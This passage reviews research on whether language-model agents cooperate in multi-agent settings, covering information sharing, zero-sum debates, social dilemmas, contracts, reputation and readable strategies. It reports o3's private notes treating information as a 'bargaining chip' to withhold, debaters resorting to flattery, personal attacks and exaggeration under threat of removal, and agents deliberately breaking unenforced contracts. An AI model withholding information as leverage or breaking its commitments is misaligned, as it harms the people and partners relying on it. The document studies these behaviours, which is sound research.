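Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was bad at asking for it. OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when others' help was guaranteed and very badly when its copies had to help one another. This may be explained by its private notes, where a keyword search found language about withholding information or using it as leverage in 39.3% of notes. In one, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The search found no such language in the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

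The o3 agents responded more to their own revenue than to clearer instructions, and seem to have treated a shared task as a market. Paying the sender $1,000 for each piece it sent, a tenth of the value of a task, raised their output from 34 tasks to 100. Spelling out the best procedure raised it only to 63.

Yadav and colleagues attribute the whole shortfall under automated requests to withholding, delaying or altering information. Their other measurements don't quite support this, because two models also failed to submit many tasks for which they already had every piece, which isn't a refusal to help anyone. With requests automated, o3 submitted only 42.6% of these tasks and o3-mini submitted 60.7%. Both submitted all of them when answers were automated.

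The o3-mini result is especially hard to attribute to unwillingness. Automating its requests cut its output by about two thirds, but the agents still answered 76.5% of requests, and only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes contained language about withholding. The many automatic messages may have distracted the agents from their own tasks. The evidence of unwillingness is much stronger for o3, because both its notes and the effect of the bonus support that explanation.

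A wish to be ahead could also play a part, because the prompt displayed every agent's revenue. Hiding these revenues raised output by 22% for o3 and 49% for GPT-5-mini but lowered it by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4. The same change also removed system messages and the agents' earlier private notes, so the effect of hiding the revenues can't be isolated.

Yadav and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's general capability and its output. They tested only eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, so there could still be a moderate relationship, but their results show that a strong model can do badly at an easy form of cooperation.

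### Debates with only one winner

Instructions can also turn a shared task into a contest. In a multi-agent debate, several models propose answers, read one another's proposals and revise their own to reach a better answer together. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told the debaters that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform. The prompt still made completing the task the first priority.

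Four models debated: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. Another model scored their texts for exaggerated claims about their own work, alarmist language, personal attacks and flattery, which the researchers combined into an "over-competition" score. The score barely registered in ordinary debates but rose sharply under the threat of removal, especially when the question had no single right answer:

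| Task | Over-competition | Quality of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact | 0.07 to 0.19 | Accuracy fell from 0.24 to 0.20 |
| Open research questions | 0.25 to 1.15 | Factuality fell from 0.28 to 0.10 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 to 1.18 | Factuality fell from 0.50 to 0.26 |

This result shows how easily a prompt can change the weight an agent gives to others' success, and that the change can make the work worse. It is not evidence that the models wanted to beat one another, because they were following an instruction. Boasting may have been a sensible way to win, since a debater won only if an evaluator adopted its proposal.

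Adding a judge to comment on the quality of each proposal lowered the over-competition score for persuasive essays from 1.18 to 0.71 and made the answers more factual. On the fact-finding task, however, adding the judge reduced accuracy from 0.20 to 0.10, a larger drop than the contest had caused. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the debaters agree too soon and discouraged the guesses that a hard search requires.

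## How often agents cooperate in social dilemmas, and what changes it

Two experiments from April 2026 seem to contradict each other. Tewolde and colleagues found that current models almost always defect in social dilemmas, while Affonso found cooperation rates as high as 71.5%. Both experiments gave the actions neutral labels, so the word "cooperate" can't have caused the difference.

### One round or ten

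Tewolde and colleagues' low rates come from one-shot games. The six models they tested had an average score of 0.07 across four dilemmas, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. Even GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, kept its unit instead of contributing it about 80% of the time in the public goods game.

One of the four games, the traveler's dilemma, requires more reasoning than spotting a dominant action. Two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both players get that amount. If they differ, the player who named the lower price gets that price plus $2, and the other gets that price minus $2. The pair does best if both name $5. However, a player who expects $5 earns more by naming $4, one who expects $4 earns more by naming $3, and the same reasoning leads down to $2. The newer models also defected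 in this game, so they either followed this reasoning or remembered its conclusion.

Affonso's experiment differed in several ways:

| | Tewolde and colleagues | Affonso |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | One | Ten, with the number announced |
| Stated goal | Maximise own total points | None |
| Other players | The same six models | Fixed strategies, plus other models for the 16 mostly cheaper models |
| Games behind the main figure | Four | Ten |

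The choice of models doesn't explain the conflict, because both experiments included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In Affonso's games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 69% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 57%, but both almost always defected in the one-shot games.

The number of rounds explains much more. When Tewolde and colleagues had the same players meet repeatedly, still telling them to maximise their own points, the average rose from 0.07 to 0.59. The lack of a stated goal in Affonso's study may explain some of the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still cooperated in 32% of games in that study's tenth and final round. Telling it to maximise its own points might have eliminated this cooperation, but so might removing the nine earlier rounds with the same partner. Running the one-shot games with and without the stated goal would separate the two explanations.

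Neither rounds nor goals can explain the spread among Affonso's own 25 models, since they all got the same prompts.

### When another round makes cooperation worthwhile

Repetition helps because defecting now can lose points later. As the example of Ana and Ben showed, cooperating with a partner who never forgives a defection is at least as good as defecting in the standard prisoner's dilemma if the chance δ of another round is 1/2 or more. For other payoffs, the same comparison gives a minimum of

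δ = (lone defector's payoff − mutual cooperation) / (lone defector's payoff − mutual defection).

Affonso's ten games include four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Under an uncertain ending, they would have these minimums:

| Version | Both cooperate | Both defect | Lone defector | Lone cooperator | Minimum δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Standard | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 |
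| Medium | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Harsh | 3 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0.67 |

A forgiving partner is easier to exploit. Against tit-for-tat in the standard version, a player can earn 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on by alternating between defecting and cooperating. Steady cooperation earns at least as much only if δ is 2/3 or more. Against a partner that cooperates no matter what, defecting always earns more.

An agent that understands this should cooperate less when the chance of another round falls below the minimum. Tewolde and colleagues tried chances of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in a prisoner's dilemma and found that cooperation hardly changed. This is little evidence about the agents' understanding, because the minimum with those payoffs was 0.5, so even an agent that calculated correctly would have had no reason to change its behaviour. A chance of 0.3 would be a better test. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic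 Intelligence in Large Language Models*, also varied the chance of the game ending, in tournaments between commercial models and classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. They interpret their results as evidence that models can reason about goals in competitive settings.

If players know that round 10 is the last, a self-interested player defects in it because there are no later rounds to protect. If both players expect this, cooperating in round 9 can't win cooperation in round 10, so both defect in round 9 too. The same argument applies to round 8 and every earlier round. This reasoning, called backward induction, predicts defection from the start.

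The prediction depends on each player being sure that the other reasons this way. Against the unforgiving partner described above, defecting in all ten rounds of the standard game earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points, while cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32.

Even a small chance that the partner is the unforgiving kind can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose the partner is that kind with probability *q* and otherwise always defects. A player who defects throughout earns 14 against the unforgiving partner and 10 against the one who always defects. A player who cooperates until the partner defects, but always defects in round 10, earns 32 against the first and 9 against the second. The second plan earns more on average when *q* is above 1/19, or about 5%. The economist David Kreps and colleagues made a more general version of this argument in 1982.

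An agent that defects from round 1 may therefore know the textbook argument and still play badly. Defecting that early makes sense only if the agent is more than 94% sure that its partner won't return cooperation.

### Who still cooperates in the last round

Affonso's models played games with a known last round. The table shows how often some of them cooperated, as a percentage of games:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
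|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds. Some Claude models cooperated far more often than that, and the Gemini models cooperated less often.

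Gemini 3 Pro played close to the best reply to a partner that returns cooperation. Its behaviour changed exactly when its choice could no longer affect later payoffs, as we would expect from an agent that understands how the rounds are connected. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, did nearly the same.

Even so, "cooperate, then defect at the end" is a well-known strategy, and a model could repeat it without calculating anything. Qwen3-32B seemed to repeat it in Bin Tareaf's altered prisoner's dilemma, where defecting in the last round lowered its score. Nobody has reported the same test for Gemini 3 Pro in these experiments, so its last-round defection is good but incomplete evidence of understanding.

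The Claude results are harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but concedes that they may just not apply backward induction. Over all rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. If it did the same in round 10, its 57% figure mostly reflects how many partners were still cooperating, and probably doesn't mean that the model was undecided.

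In the standard game, an agent needs more concern for its partner's points to cooperate with a cooperator than with a defector. An agent with enough fixed concern to cooperate with cooperators in the last round should therefore cooperate with defectors too. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never cooperated with defectors, so a fixed concern for the partner's points would not produce this behaviour.

A dislike of unequal results fits better. Defecting against a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the partner with 0. If β is again the value an agent loses for each point it is ahead, defecting is worth 5 − 5β to the agent, which is less than the 3 it gets from cooperating when β is above 0.4. Cooperating with a defector would leave the agent with 0 and far behind, so it defects. A habit of copying the partner would produce the same choices. Affonso's four versions could help distinguish these explanations,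 because an agent that dislikes unequal results would need a β above 0.25 to cooperate with a cooperator in the mild version and above about 0.57 in the harsh one, while a habit wouldn't depend on the payoffs. The published last-round rates combine all the games, which hides any such difference.

Gemini 3 Pro's pattern is thus stronger evidence of understanding, but Claude Opus 4.6 may be the better partner. In ten standard rounds, two players who always cooperate get 30 points each, and two who defect only in the last round get 28 each. If a player who always cooperates meets one who defects only in the last round, the cooperator gets 27 and the defector gets 32.

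### Why some models cooperate more than others

Part of the gap between models comes from who they played against. Affonso tested nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, only against fixed strategies, once per combination. The other 16 models also played each other, and many of them defected often. Claude Opus 4.6's partner had cooperated in the previous round in 72% of cases, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

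Haiku cooperated 68.5% of the time after its partner cooperated and 5.1% of the time after its partner defected. We estimate that if its partners had cooperated as often as Opus's did, Haiku's cooperation rate after the first round would have been about 51% instead of 37%, closing 14 points of the 32-point gap between the two models. The true effect of partners is probably smaller, since a model that cooperates more also gets more cooperation in return.

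Opponents can't explain the lowest rates. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time even when its partner had just cooperated:

| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash hardly ever cooperated right after a partner defected, so Affonso calls it a grudge-holder. But tit-for-tat would score 0% on this measure, even though it forgives as soon as the partner cooperates again. Identifying a grudge requires checking what a model does after a partner has defected and then returned to cooperation. Llama, oddly, cooperated more with defectors. This could result from combining ten games, if its partners happened to defect more in the games where Llama cooperated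 more.

In some of the ten games, a low cooperation rate is weak evidence of selfishness because the game doesn't measure willingness to help the group. One is the El Farol problem, in which players choose whether to visit a bar that is worth visiting only if fewer than 60% of them go, and neither choice is better for the player but worse for everyone. In another game, players harvest from a shared resource that collapses if they take more than 70 units in total. Unharvested units are worth nothing, so the group earns most by taking exactly 70, although Affonso describes the social optimum as well below that. In the harsh prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator raises the pair's total from 6 points to 7.

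The differences between generations are too large for most of these doubts to explain, at least among OpenAI's small models. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, all tested in the same way. OpenAI's larger models followed no steady trend, with 53.7% for GPT-4.1, 23.0% for GPT-5.3 and 48.4% for GPT-5.4. Cooperation rose in Google's Flash models, from 8.3% in version 2.0 to 56.8% in version 3, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro. Affonso attributes such shifts to how each company trains its models, which is plausible, but the experiment can't show which part of the training is responsible.

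### Reasoning models as free-riders

Training models to reason step by step may make them less cooperative. In June 2025, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reported that reasoning models tend to free-ride in a public goods game played by seven copies of the same model. They counted an agent as a free-rider in a round if it contributed no more than 5 of its 20 tokens.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Average earnings per round |
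|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 29.5% | 37.0 |

The last five rows are reasoning models. The two other conventional models in the experiment, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, never free-rode either. Each agent earns 52 tokens per round if everyone contributes everything, and 40 if nobody contributes. The o1-mini agents ended up earning about 40. In its reasoning, o1-mini wrote that one of the two groups had no way to enforce cooperation and concluded that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. This is correct for a self-interested agent in a large group and shows that the model identified the incentives correctly, but seven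 agents who all reason this way earn less than if they all contributed.

o3-mini's average contribution rose with each increase in reasoning effort, which doesn't fit the simple claim that more reasoning means less cooperation. At high effort, however, the agents lost their gains by punishing each other. A punishment takes 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target, while a reward moves a token from one agent to another. With contributions of 12.6 tokens, each agent would have earned about 47.5 tokens per round without punishments, but punishments destroyed more than 10 of them. Conventional models all rewarded more than they punished, while people did the reverse in the experiment that inspired this one.

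The comparison also involved different models, which differ in more than reasoning. Later experiments that compare the same model with and without reasoning are more informative. In Affonso's games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without its thinking mode and 39.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. Tewolde and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash defected in one-shot dilemmas with or without reasoning. They guess that developers now train all models on written reasoning, so a model may have learned the conclusions of that reasoning even if it answers immediately.

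Other comparisons of the same model with and without written reasoning also support the original claim. Written reasoning almost eliminated cooperation by Llama-3-70B in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's games and by Qwen3-8B in Bin Tareaf's games.

These findings are compatible if reasoning mainly replaces a model's first answer with a calculated one. Reasoning could then reduce cooperation more in a model that cooperates by habit than in one that already defects by habit. The effect also depends on the game. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave the agents new identifiers in every round, so an agent couldn't build a relationship with a particular partner. Against a partner who remembers past rounds, the same self-interested calculation can favour cooperation, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro until the last round.

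### Prompts that point out the joint gain

What a prompt tells an agent about the future can also change its play. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested this with agents based on Gemini Pro. In one game, two agents bid for shares of a resource. An agent that bids *x* against *y* earns

2*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

At the Nash equilibrium, both agents bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half of the resource but earns 0.9. Each agent then has an incentive to raise its bid to about 0.35, which would earn it 1.21 and leave the other with 0.35.

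Yao and colleagues used several kinds of prompt in this game and a second one about quantities:

- When they told agents to maximise their payoff in the current round and ignore the future, play settled at the Nash equilibrium.
- When they told agents to maximise their total over several rounds, the agents recognised that the game was repeated but changed their actions slowly. The outcome depended on their random first moves.
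- When they added advice on cooperation, the agents lowered their bids and came close to the best joint result.

Yao and colleagues conclude that agents tend to cooperate when they have several rounds and know that the game isn't zero-sum. But in the bidding prompt, the researchers also explained that if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, the shares would stay the same and costs would fall. They told the agent to bid low as a signal, match low bids and punish high ones. The agents were therefore partly following a plan they had been given, and without that plan, the longer horizon was not enough to produce reliable cooperation.

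The agents still had to work out the payoffs. In one run, an agent bid 0.1 while its partner bid 0.2. The agent correctly calculated that its profit of about 0.57 was higher than the 0.50 it had earned before, and that both would earn 0.90 if the partner also bid 0.1. It kept its bid low. Following advice this way requires some understanding of the payoffs, but less than discovering the joint gain would.

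The second game was a form of Cournot competition, in which each agent chooses a quantity and earns that quantity times (15 − the total). Both agents began at the Nash quantity of 5, earning 25 each. By round 5 both had moved to 3.75, earning about 28.1 each, which is the best joint result. An agent whose partner chooses 3.75 can earn the most, about 31.6, by choosing 5.625. By the formula above, self-interested agents facing an unforgiving partner can sustain the joint result if the chance of another round is at least 9/17, or about 0.53.

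The researchers then made one player defect by setting its quantity to 5.625. The other agent raised its quantity to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the researchers cut the defector's quantity to 2.5. In the last round of another run, an agent chose 5.25, the exact best reply to the 4.5 its partner had just played.

Yao and colleagues describe these changes as trust and altruism. They calculate a weight θ on the partner's payoff that would make each choice optimal in a single round:

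θ = (15 − 2 × own quantity − partner's quantity) / partner's quantity.

When both choose 3.75, θ is 1, as if each agent cared equally about both payoffs. However, a selfish agent that wanted to keep its partner cooperating would make the same choice and get the same θ. θ fell to zero in the last round, which suggests that the agents were selfish in this way. If they had cared about each other's payoffs, they would still have had a reason to hold back with no rounds left to play.

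With more than two agents, cooperation failed when each agent saw only the total quantity. Yao and colleagues consider this irrational, because an agent's payoff depends only on its own quantity and the total. But the failure may have been a reasonable response to missing information, because the agents also didn't know how many others were playing. Without the number of players, an agent can't calculate an equal share of the best joint total, which is 7.5.

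### Telling an agent that everyone's well-being is linked

Another kind of prompt states the value of cooperation without mentioning payoffs. Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) propose building four ideas from Buddhist traditions into AI systems in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*. One is non-duality, the idea that self and other are not fundamentally separate. The prompt for it tells a model that "the well-being of all entities is interdependent" and that exploiting others ultimately harms the whole. A combined prompt adds the other three ideas: mindfulness, holding beliefs lightly, and care for all beings.

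In their first experiment, they gave GPT-4o 100 potentially harmful requests under seven prompting conditions, and GPT-4o also graded the answers out of 100. The average score was 59.4 with no added text, 71.3 with the non-duality prompt and 74.7 with the combined prompt. The standardised difference between the first and last scores (Cohen's *d*) was 0.96, which is large. But 40% of the grade depended on wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance, which the prompts come close to asking for. The experiment also wasn't a game, since the requests involved no other player whose choices could affect the result.

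A later version of the work adds a prisoner's dilemma and reports a Cohen's *d* above 7 for both cooperation and joint reward. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. A value of 7 means that the groups hardly overlap, but not necessarily that cooperation became universal. For example, if runs of the same prompt typically differ by 3 percentage points, a rise in cooperation from 40% to 61% would give a *d* of 7. More cooperation also automatically increases joint reward. In the standard game, the pair earns 2 points in total if neither player cooperates, 5 if one does and 6 if both do, so the rise in joint reward is not separate evidence of understanding.

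Pairing such an agent with a partner that always defects does not clearly show whether the agent is only following orders. In the standard game, cooperating with a constant defector lowers the agent's payoff from 1 to 0 and raises the partner's from 1 to 5. An agent that really counts both players' results equally should accept this, because the total rises from 2 to 5. Over ten rounds, it would end with 0 and its partner with 50. The agent's user might be unhappy, but the agent would have understood the payoffs and applied the values in its prompt correctly. An agent that simply obeyed the prompt's tone would also cooperate.

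If the agent stopped cooperating, it would be acting more like Claude Opus 4.6, which usually defects after its partner does. This might protect its user better, but the agent would be responding to the partner's conduct instead of giving equal weight to both sides.

Changing the payoffs would reveal more. Suppose helping takes 3 points from the agent and gives its partner 1, while not helping changes nothing. An agent that values both players' points equally should now refuse to help, since helping lowers the total by 2. If it helps anyway because the prompt says that everyone's well-being is linked, it is following the prompt's wording without checking how the payoffs are linked.

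## Whether agents use contracts, mediators, reputation and readable strategies

Changing the rules can make cooperation in a player's own interest, for example by letting players sign a contract that fines defectors or by showing future partners how they behaved. Even a selfish agent should then switch from defecting to cooperating if it understands how the payoffs are linked. A kind agent would have cooperated before the change, and an agent repeating the textbook answer would still defect afterwards.

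Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval to test this. They had six models play four social dilemmas, first without any extra rules and then with four "cooperation mechanisms". Players can still defect under every mechanism, and no mechanism adds points to the game.

### How the four mechanisms work

In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore earns a player 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

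The simplest mechanism is repetition. After each round, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again, and they see what everyone did in the last three rounds.

With reputation, players get a new partner each round and see that partner's record. A basic record shows the partner's recent games. A fuller one also shows the earlier games of the players the partner met, and of the players they met in turn. Suppose Ben defected against Carl, who had cheated someone the round before. Ben looks like a cheat on the basic record, because only the fuller one shows that he was punishing Carl for cheating.

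A mediator is a third party that can play on a player's behalf. Its plan is public and depends on how many players delegate their move to it. A good plan for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. If Ben delegates, Ana gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by staying out. If Ben stays out, Ana gets the same payoff from delegating as from defecting. A mediator that also cooperated when only one player delegated would fail, because if Ben delegated, Ana could stay out, defect and get 3.

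A contract attaches a payment to each action. Suppose it makes a defector pay the other player 2:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Ana defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Defecting against a cooperator now earns 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 3. Cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2, and if both defect, their payments cancel out. Cooperating is therefore the dominant action, as it would be with any payment above 1.

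The agents design the mediators and contracts themselves, in stages:

1. Each agent proposes a mediator or a contract.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and approves as many as it likes. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and a random draw breaks ties.
3. If the winner is a contract, each agent decides whether to sign it. It takes effect only if everyone signs.
4. The agents play the game. If there is a mediator, delegating is an extra action.

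Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these mechanisms can support cooperation. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that is better for every player, a mediator or a contract lets the players reach the better outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing its plan at any point in the game. Repetition and the fuller reputation record also make this possible if another round is likely enough. For the basic record, they prove only that the players can reach the better outcome in a Nash equilibrium, which may not be subgame perfect.

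Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. For example, if everyone else refuses to sign a contract, one agent's signature has no effect. Agents therefore have to find the better outcome and expect others to find it too.

### Which mechanisms raised cooperation

Every combination of models played each game three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions. On the table's scale, 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. Tewolde and colleagues calculated the averages, and the scores for single games follow from their published payoffs. In their version of the trust game, the investor and the partner choose at the same time.

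| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, basic record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

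The averages measure how much the whole group cooperated, because contract payments only move points between players. A single model's score can be misleading because it includes those payments. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have earned if every player had cooperated without payments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

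They also simulated users repeatedly switching to the models that earned most. The six models began with equal shares of the population, and the more successful ones gained share over 1,000 steps. The models themselves did not learn during the simulation. The average rose to 0.992 with repetition, 1.000 with mediators and 0.999 with contracts, because weaker players such as GPT-4o lost share and the remaining models cooperated almost perfectly with one another. Without a mechanism, the average fell to 0.021.

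The rise under contracts shows that the models respond to incentives, but choosing an action is easy once a good contract is in force. Designing the contract is harder, because an agent has to work out how payments will change the other players' best choices.

The models were fairly good at proposing contracts that encourage cooperation. In the public goods game, 94% of their proposed contracts made cooperating weakly dominant, meaning it never earned a player less than defecting and sometimes earned more. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% did. The trust game was harder. Claude succeeded 83% of the time there, and the other models 50% to 67%. A group often needed only one good proposal, because the other agents could vote for it.

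A badly designed contract would be a useful further test. If it took only 0.5 points from a defector, defecting would still be the dominant action. An agent that calculated its payoffs would defect whether or not it signed, while an agent that treated any signed contract as a cue to cooperate would lose points.

### Why reputation helped least

Models usually punished a bad record, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round. They cooperated more with a partner that had just cooperated, but still less than with a newcomer who had no record, which weakens the reason to build a good record.

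The average was lower with the fuller record, even though that record should have helped models tell punishment from cheating. The difference may be due to chance, because it is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Another possible reason is that the fuller record is hard to read, because the prompt nests one player's history inside another's. In the prisoner's dilemma, models also earned more when they saw two past rounds than when they saw three.

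With the basic record, average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 1.536 to 1.407 and 1.321 as the chance of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.9. This is strange, because a good reputation is worth more when future rounds are more likely. With the fuller record, average payoffs were 1.467, 1.358 and 1.406, with no steady trend.

This suggests that the models did not understand why reputation matters, but part of the pattern may come from the scoring. Tewolde and colleagues played a fixed number of rounds and weighted each by the chance that the game would have lasted that long. The first round makes up about 30% of the score when the chance of continuing after each round is 0.7, but only about 10% when it is 0.9. Suppose players earn 1.9 on average in the first round and 1.3 in every later round. Their score would fall from 1.48 to 1.36 between those two settings even if they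 played the same way in both. A drop in earnings after the first round is plausible because models trusted newcomers more than partners with a good record. Cooperation rates for each round would show how much of the pattern comes from the models' behavior rather than the scoring.

Reputation worked better in an experiment where agents described one another's behaviour in words. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a donation game in which a donor can pay a cost *c* to give a larger benefit *b* to a recipient it will never meet again. The donor becomes a recipient in the next round. Suppose that giving now earns the donor a gift in that round, and that a payoff then counts for a fraction γ of the same payoff now. The donor should give when γ*b* ≥ *c*. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, γ has to be at least 0.2.

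Reputation can sustain giving only if later partners learn what the donor did. If only the donor and recipient know, selfish players should never give. Zhu and colleagues compared games with and without public gossip, in which the recipient tells everyone how the donor behaved. Without gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 and LLaMA 4 Maverick never gave, while GPT-4o Mini gave 36% of the time. Across eight models, gossip consistently raised cooperation. Reasoning models tended to give when reputation made it worthwhile and to refuse when it did not, as an agent that understood the incentives would.

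These agents had more help than those in CoopEval. They were prompted to reflect on how to improve their long-term results, and the gossip included a judgement of the donor as well as a report of the action. Some prompts also explained the equilibrium. Together, the two experiments suggest that models can recognise the value of a reputation but struggle to work out from a raw record whom to trust.

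### Agreements that nobody enforces

CoopEval's harness collects contract payments automatically, but many real agreements depend on the parties keeping their promises. Newer models often break such promises when told to maximise their own results. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol as customers and suppliers in an 11-week catering contract, where the customer pays in some weeks and the supplier delivers in others. Each model dealt with a program that kept the contract until it saw a breach, then stopped dealing.

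The agents broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and role. GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 90% of its games as a customer, typically by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. The supplier could no longer respond, so the reasoning is the same as for defecting in a known last round. GPT-5.6-Sol earned 366.1 on average, compared with 343.8 for a program that kept to the contract.

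Some breaches were less well judged. As a supplier, Gemini broke the contract first in 16% of games but earned less than the program that complied. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classified 93.6% of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 55.6% of suppliers'.

Telling agents not to break the contract first, or telling them they would deal with the other party again, cut such breaches to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Agents that were told not to breach first may simply have obeyed. The effect of mentioning future dealings is better evidence of understanding, because that prompt changes the consequences of a breach instead of forbidding it.

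*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared broken promises with enforced contracts in a board game. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares, and each move uses up a chip of the matching colour. One player has mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. A player who reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, and a player who doesn't reach it gets nothing.

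On half of the 80 boards, Red can finish alone with 70 points, while Blue gets nothing without Red's help. If both finish by the shortest route, they earn 140 in total. Both could therefore gain if Blue paid Red for helping, for example if Red ended with 80 and Blue with 60. In games without contracts, each of the six models played a copy of itself, and the two players never both did better on these boards than they would have alone. Agents also broke 32% of their promises to pay for a partner's move.

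When code enforced the contracts the agents negotiated, the joint result across all boards rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On the unequal boards, Blue's average reward rose by 68%, but Red's did not change significantly. In 49% of these contracts, each player covered the same number of squares for the other. The agents saw that a deal would help Blue finish, but Red seldom got a share of the gain.

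Contracts in ordinary language sometimes made agents less likely to finish. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a contract in code, and only 46% with a language contract, which another model enforced by reading the negotiation. Each player needed two chips from the other, but both kinds of contract covered only about 1.3 squares per player, so the agents still had to trade. With language contracts, they proposed fewer than half as many further deals, and when they refused one, they usually cited the contract as the reason, although counting the chips they still needed would have shown that the contract was not enough.

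### Strategies that the other side can read

Players can also make a promise credible by submitting programs that act for them and showing each other the code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described this idea in 2004. He called a set of programs a program equilibrium if no player gains by submitting a different program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the example of a program that cooperates only if the other player's program is equivalent to it.

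In the standard prisoner's dilemma, two such programs cooperate and earn 3 each. If Ana submits a program that always defects, Ben's program reads the code and defects too, so she gets 1 instead of 3. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once.

To use readable strategies, an agent has to predict what a program will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests this skill with SPARC, a benchmark of 239 strategies that people wrote for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model reads each strategy's code and predicts whether the strategy will cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. In some versions, the researchers hid the strategies' names or replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

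| Model | Original code | Strategy names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, with written reasoning | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, with written reasoning | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
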